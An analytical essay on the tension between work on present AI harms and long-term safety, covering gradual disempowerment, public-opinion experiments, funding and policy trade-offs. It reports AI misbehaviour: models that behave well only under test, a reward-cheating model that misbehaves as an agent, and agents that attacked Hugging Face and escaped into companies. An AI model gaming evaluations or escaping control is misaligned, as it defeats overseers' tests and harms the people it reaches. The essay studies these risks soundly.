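*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over companies and governments without AI malfunctioning or anyone misusing it. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because both need people's work. Wages fund most consumer spending, and taxes on wages help fund governments. If AI did the work more cheaply, competition would push employers to replace people. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would then have less reason to listen to its citizens. Citizens might try to use the state to protect themselves, but AI companies could spend their growing wealth on influencing it.

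Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century. This is good evidence that the economy still depends on people, so the central change they describe had not yet appeared in those figures. Market pressure to automate is real, but the later steps, in which whole populations permanently lose their influence, are a forecast based on incentives.

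If the forecast of gradual disempowerment is right, some work on present harms could make matters worse. Amsterdam returned to its caseworkers because Smart Check failed. A fair and accurate model would have given the city a reason to replace them, and other cities a reason to do the same. Colorado's right to a human review is more useful against gradual disempowerment, provided reviewers can overrule the software in practice. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent disempowerment, so the usual technical work on long-term safety would not be enough either.

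### Is alignment a different problem?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, argued in a 2022 post that AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. He worried that companies would use alignment methods to make systems extremely cautious and inoffensive, and that people annoyed by these systems would turn against alignment. But he thought that trying the methods on existing systems could help researchers learn what works.

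In a reply, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, agreed with the warning but wanted more emphasis on the benefits. He found it hard to imagine making current AI go very well without developing tools and laws that people could use later. Safe self-driving cars, for instance, would require better ways to detect unfamiliar situations. Good recommendation software would need to distinguish what people want from what they click on. Laws against discriminatory AI would define harm and create a bureaucracy that could delay risky systems.

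Christiano was not persuaded that these lessons would help with his own research. He was also working on detecting anomalies, but mainly to catch an AI that gives people believable answers instead of true ones, or that behaves well only when its situation looks like a test. Neither is a pressing problem for a self-driving car, because engineers can check where the road was. He also thought that rules suited to catastrophic risk would look extremely different from rules on discrimination.

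Casper answered that any misaligned model must have some inputs that make it do bad things, so a tool that finds hidden misalignment should also find ordinary faults. If so, long-term research helps with present problems, but a tool built for ordinary faults might still miss a model that was hiding its aims. Such a model might behave well while it is being tested, whereas a self-driving car that fails to see a cyclist makes the same mistake whether or not an engineer is watching.

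The disagreement is partly about which present problems to work on. Chatbots and agents have much more in common with the systems that worry Christiano than cars and credit scores do. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) would count all research aimed at reducing harm from AI as safety research, including work on bias and privacy. They argue that the boundaries of a field affect who works together and whom politicians consult. A broader definition might therefore lead researchers to borrow more from each other, but they would still need to test each borrowed method on the new problem.

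### When success gives false security

Andrew Critch and David Krueger warned in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) that methods which work on present systems may fail on stronger ones and give their developers a false sense of security.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned. A test has caught 90 per cent of misaligned models in the past and never fails a safe one. If the new model passes, its developer can calculate that the chance of misalignment is now about 2 per cent. But if the model is so good at recognising tests that the true detection rate is only 10 per cent, the chance is still about 18 per cent. A developer who would have held the model back at 18 per cent might release it at 2 per cent, and would have been safer without the test.

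MacDiarmid and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale. When they gave their cheating model ordinary training from human feedback, it behaved well in tests that resembled chats but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. A company that only sold a chatbot might have considered the problem solved. Training on more varied situations worked better, but the researchers found this remedy because they knew the model was misaligned and kept looking.

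Developers can use the same approach to check their tests, by deliberately training a flawed version of each new model and seeing whether the usual tests catch it. This would show when a test had stopped working on deliberate faults, though faults that arise by themselves might be harder to detect.

This objection applies less to legal powers than to technical methods. A regulator's right to inspect a company's records or stop a training run still applies when models become more capable. But the regulator has to know when to use it, and may rely on the same tests as the company.

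## Do the two kinds of work compete for attention, money and law?

Near-term and long-term work may compete even when they share causes and methods, because a regulator can't send the same inspector to an AI laboratory and a hiring firm on the same day. Critics have argued since 2023 that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms. A June 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday "when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* asks in reply why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and about how they connect.

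Both sides have mostly asserted their views on whether one kind of work distracts from the other, without testing them. This is a question of cause and effect, and there is some evidence on it.

### What headlines do to people's worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. Participants were American in the first and third experiments, and half American and half British in the second. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts differed in content but not much in tone.

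Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
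| Likelihood of present harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk and, if anything, slightly more worried about present harms too in the first experiment. The exception was a 0.42-point fall in worry about present harms in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests (adjusted *p* = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not replicate this fall. Judging by its *p*-value, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely, at least among Americans. It included no Britons, so it can't rule out a different reaction in Britain.

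In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs, but much weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. Participants can also rate both dangers eight out of ten, while a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon or a newspaper with one technology reporter has to choose between them. Hoes is more careful than the paper's title. She says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

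*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI overlook documented social and environmental harms. Both findings could be right, because an official can worry about bias and still leave it off the agenda.

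### What happened after the warnings of 2023

Public attention to present harms did not collapse after the *Statement on AI Risk*. Google searches for prominent critics of the industry, and for groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League, were about as common as before or more so. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. But ChatGPT had increased interest in almost everything about AI, so attention to present harms might have grown more without the warnings.

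Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four discussions of risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth was about harm to society. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. This division of labour is reasonable if those bodies have enough staff and the necessary powers, but New York's experience with its hiring law shows that they may not.

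Warnings of extinction also seem to be poor at mobilising people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them more likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk had the lowest average score.

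Three messages per theme is very few, so one badly chosen message can sharply lower a theme's score. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of a single line about an AI therapist. The result is also less uniform than the paper's abstract suggests, since people aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth out of six. The survey took place in October 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack may have made loss of control easier to imagine.

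Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to prevent catastrophes, and they advise campaigning first on jobs, children and relationships. They point out that worldwide Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 warnings and rose only in August 2025, after news of a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot. If they are right, people worried about extinction depend on public anger over present harms. They admit that the plan could fail if politicians adopt shallow measures, such as parental controls, and then consider the matter settled.

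### Who pays for each kind of work

Private donors now give far more to long-term safety work than they did a few years ago. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with a given sum, spent about $40 million on it in 2019. The figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which lists today's main donors, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of these figures are guesses, and the totals count some money twice because one funder gives to another.

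The best comparison on the other side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. It promised $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
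| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | AI safety |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Safer models, biosecurity, cybersecurity, young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Humanity AI | – | $100 million (yearly average) | Democracy, education, culture, work, security |

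On these numbers, donors will spend about 18 times as much on long-term safety as Humanity AI spends in an average year. That ratio is a poor measure of the total effort on each side. The foundations' list leaves out the people who do most of the enforcement, such as data protection authorities, city inspectors and discrimination lawyers, and the staff who remove abusive images from platforms. The list also includes work that has little to do with reducing harm, such as supporting human creativity.

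The categories also overlap, and a grant to stop chatbots encouraging self-harm could be counted under either. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation's safety programme covers the protection of young users alongside model safety and biological threats. The foundation's wider $1 billion pledge includes money for the effects of AI on jobs and on children's mental health, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

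The funding gap is easier to see between individual organisations. Humanity AI's first pooled grants gave $8 million to 12 organisations, and most of them, including the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, got $500,000 each (Ford Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*). FAR.AI, a safety research group, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). AI Now has other donors, and the MacArthur Foundation separately gave it $2 million, but for work on AI and national security (*$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*).

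A large funding gap doesn't show that one side took the other's money. The *AI safety funder bulletin* finds that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big safety funders have long worked in the field. As far as these figures show, the Ford Foundation has not moved its grants from workers' rights to superintelligence. Coefficient Giving distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the largest share of the couple's giving so far has gone to global health, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. If Coefficient gave less to AI safety, malaria charities would probably get the money before auditors of hiring software did.

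Even that trade-off is hard to find in 2026. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects it to give away $2 billion this year, about half of it to global health charities, according to The Next Web. (If $1 billion also goes to AI, nothing is left for Coefficient's other causes, so at least one of these round numbers must be off.)

People may be scarcer than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that Coefficient closed an open call for proposals because it wanted its staff to seek out people who could fill particular gaps, which takes more work per dollar. The bulletin counts about 110 full-time staff across all the safety funders it lists, 70 of them at Coefficient. Someone who can test a language model for bias can usually also test it for deception, and a group with $30 million can outbid a city agency for that person. Such competition for staff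 is the most plausible way for safety money to hurt near-term work, but these figures don't measure how often it happens. They also exclude researchers, many of whom would count toward both kinds of work.

The spending can also help with present harms. Coefficient helped start and still funds Redwood Research, one of the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

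### Britain takes bias off an institute's list

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

An official body for AI risk had ruled out work on bias, one of the standard present harms. Bias lost its place to other present harms at least as much as to future ones, because the government set up a team to work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, and fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms too. The decision therefore only partly matches what critics of extinction warnings had predicted.

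A House of Lords committee had already shown a similar preference, calling fears for human existence exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* lists the near-term security risks at issue as cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. Bias is not on that list, so policymakers could reject the focus on extinction and still do nothing for an applicant turned down by biased software. The article also says that neither framing captures harm in poorer countries, citing Kenya, where organised misinformation did damage before large language models existed.

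The change matters less if another British body deals with bias. The Information Commissioner's Office can investigate unfair use of personal data, as it did with police face recognition, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law. But neither was set up to test the most advanced models before release. The institute's engineers would have been well placed to find biases that appear only under realistic conditions, as in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments.

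### Did the 2026 debate over a pause crowd out other laws?

Calls to pause the development of the most capable AI grew louder after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. By then, the European Commission had already proposed delaying its rules on automated decisions and Colorado had replaced its law on them, so the louder calls can't explain either retreat.

Action on present harms continued afterwards, including the FTC's work on impersonation scams and the EU's ban on nudification tools. Most of this work began before the summer, so it doesn't show that fear of runaway AI revived interest in scams or deepfakes either. California's suit against OpenAI is a more likely example of that effect, because escaped agents had by then broken into real companies and the state could treat loss of control as an ordinary injury.

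The two kinds of work could still compete for lawmakers' time later. Congress passes few laws on technology, so a long fight over a pause or a ban on superintelligence could leave no time for a law on automated hiring. State legislatures passed many AI laws in 2025, so they have more room for both.

### Where the policies themselves conflict

Time and money can grow, but some measures against catastrophe make a present harm worse however much of either there is.

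A company that wants to stop someone from designing a biological weapon with its chatbot has to examine users' conversations, and it can't know in advance which users to check. Most of what it examines will be innocent, and some will be about users' illnesses, marriages and politics. If the company keeps the records, a government can demand them. The company can reduce this risk by scanning conversations with software and deleting everything the software doesn't flag, but it then loses the evidence it would need to notice a plan spread over several weeks.

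Monitoring computing power is less intrusive, at least at first. Training the most capable models takes so many chips that a government could require only a handful of data centres to report their largest customers. But developers keep finding ways to do the same training with less computing power. If a dangerous model takes 100 units today and the requirement halves every year, it will take about three units in five years. The government would then have to either lower its reporting threshold to three units, which would cover many universities and small companies, or let dangerous projects go unreported.

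**Restricting model weights.** Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can remove its safeguards, as the MIT influenza experiment showed. Keeping weights secret prevents that, but it also denies access to independent critics, such as researchers who want to try Karvonen and Marks's correction for hiring bias on commercial models.

Open weights allow outside scrutiny, but forgers and makers of nudification tools can use them too, so even someone who cares only about present harms has to choose between that scrutiny and fewer deepfakes. One compromise is to give approved researchers access to closed models. This works badly if the company decides whom to approve and what they may publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's evidence showed. A regulator could make those decisions instead.

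Some safety rules may be affordable only for large companies. If tests and paperwork cost $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on them, while a company with $20 million would spend half. Legislators can exempt small developers, and California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An exemption is less useful if a small company can build a dangerous model, because that model would then face fewer requirements.

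There is also a disagreement about how concentrated AI development should be, which drafting can't remove. A government worried about losing control of AI would probably find three laboratories easier to supervise than thirty. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan worry most about people accumulating power, so for them having only three laboratories is more frightening. Someone who accepts both worries has to decide how much concentration to tolerate for the sake of supervision, or look for a public body strong enough to supervise thirty.

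Many measures can serve both aims, including independent audits, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, although legislators have to define incidents broadly enough. Trippenbach and colleagues add testing before release and legal liability, which they think legislators might adopt in response to suicides linked to chatbots and later use against larger dangers. Independent auditors may need confidential data, so someone still has to write privacy rules.

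### Do the warnings serve the industry?

Many critics think companies benefit from talk of extinction. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which attracts investors. Talk of future systems may also draw regulators' attention away from the systems companies are selling now. The suspicion is reasonable, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the heads of rival companies signed the *Statement on AI Risk*.

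*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the steps in the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms. It accepts that investment in AI rose and executives became prominent, but the claim also requires evidence that the warnings caused this and that present harms received less attention as a result. The paper finds a simpler explanation for the investment: ChatGPT impressed people, money followed, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. It also notes that companies express strong concern about immediate harms in their own statements, because those harms can damage their brands. It does accept that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from present harms, as could warnings that deal only with imaginary future systems and explicitly play down current ones.

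Defenders of the Statement also reply that most of the academics who signed it did not work for AI companies. Bengio was a university professor, and Hinton had left Google earlier that month to speak freely about the dangers. This is a good answer to the claim that the warnings were marketing, but companies could still have gained from them, because an executive can use a professor's sincere warning.

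Companies' responses to binding rules are more informative. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill aimed at catastrophic harm from the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. Altman had signed the Statement the year before. Trippenbach and colleagues describe new US political funds meant to help elect legislators who would avoid regulating AI. Companies have also fought rules on present harms, as xAI did in Colorado and Minnesota. This looks more like ordinary resistance to costly regulation than a plan to replace rules on present harms with rules on catastrophic ones, or the reverse. A company can still find it useful to warn vaguely of a danger while opposing any law to address it.

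Some of the money for safety research comes from the AI industry's success. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in 2025, so it has more to give away if OpenAI prospers. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake, which was worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a non-profit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to give away any large return and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They can't profit personally now, but their grants can still grow with Anthropic's value. A researcher who depends on those grants may hesitate to recommend shutting Anthropic down. Someone who studies chatbots' effects on children with money from the OpenAI Foundation may hesitate to recommend shutting OpenAI down for the same reason.
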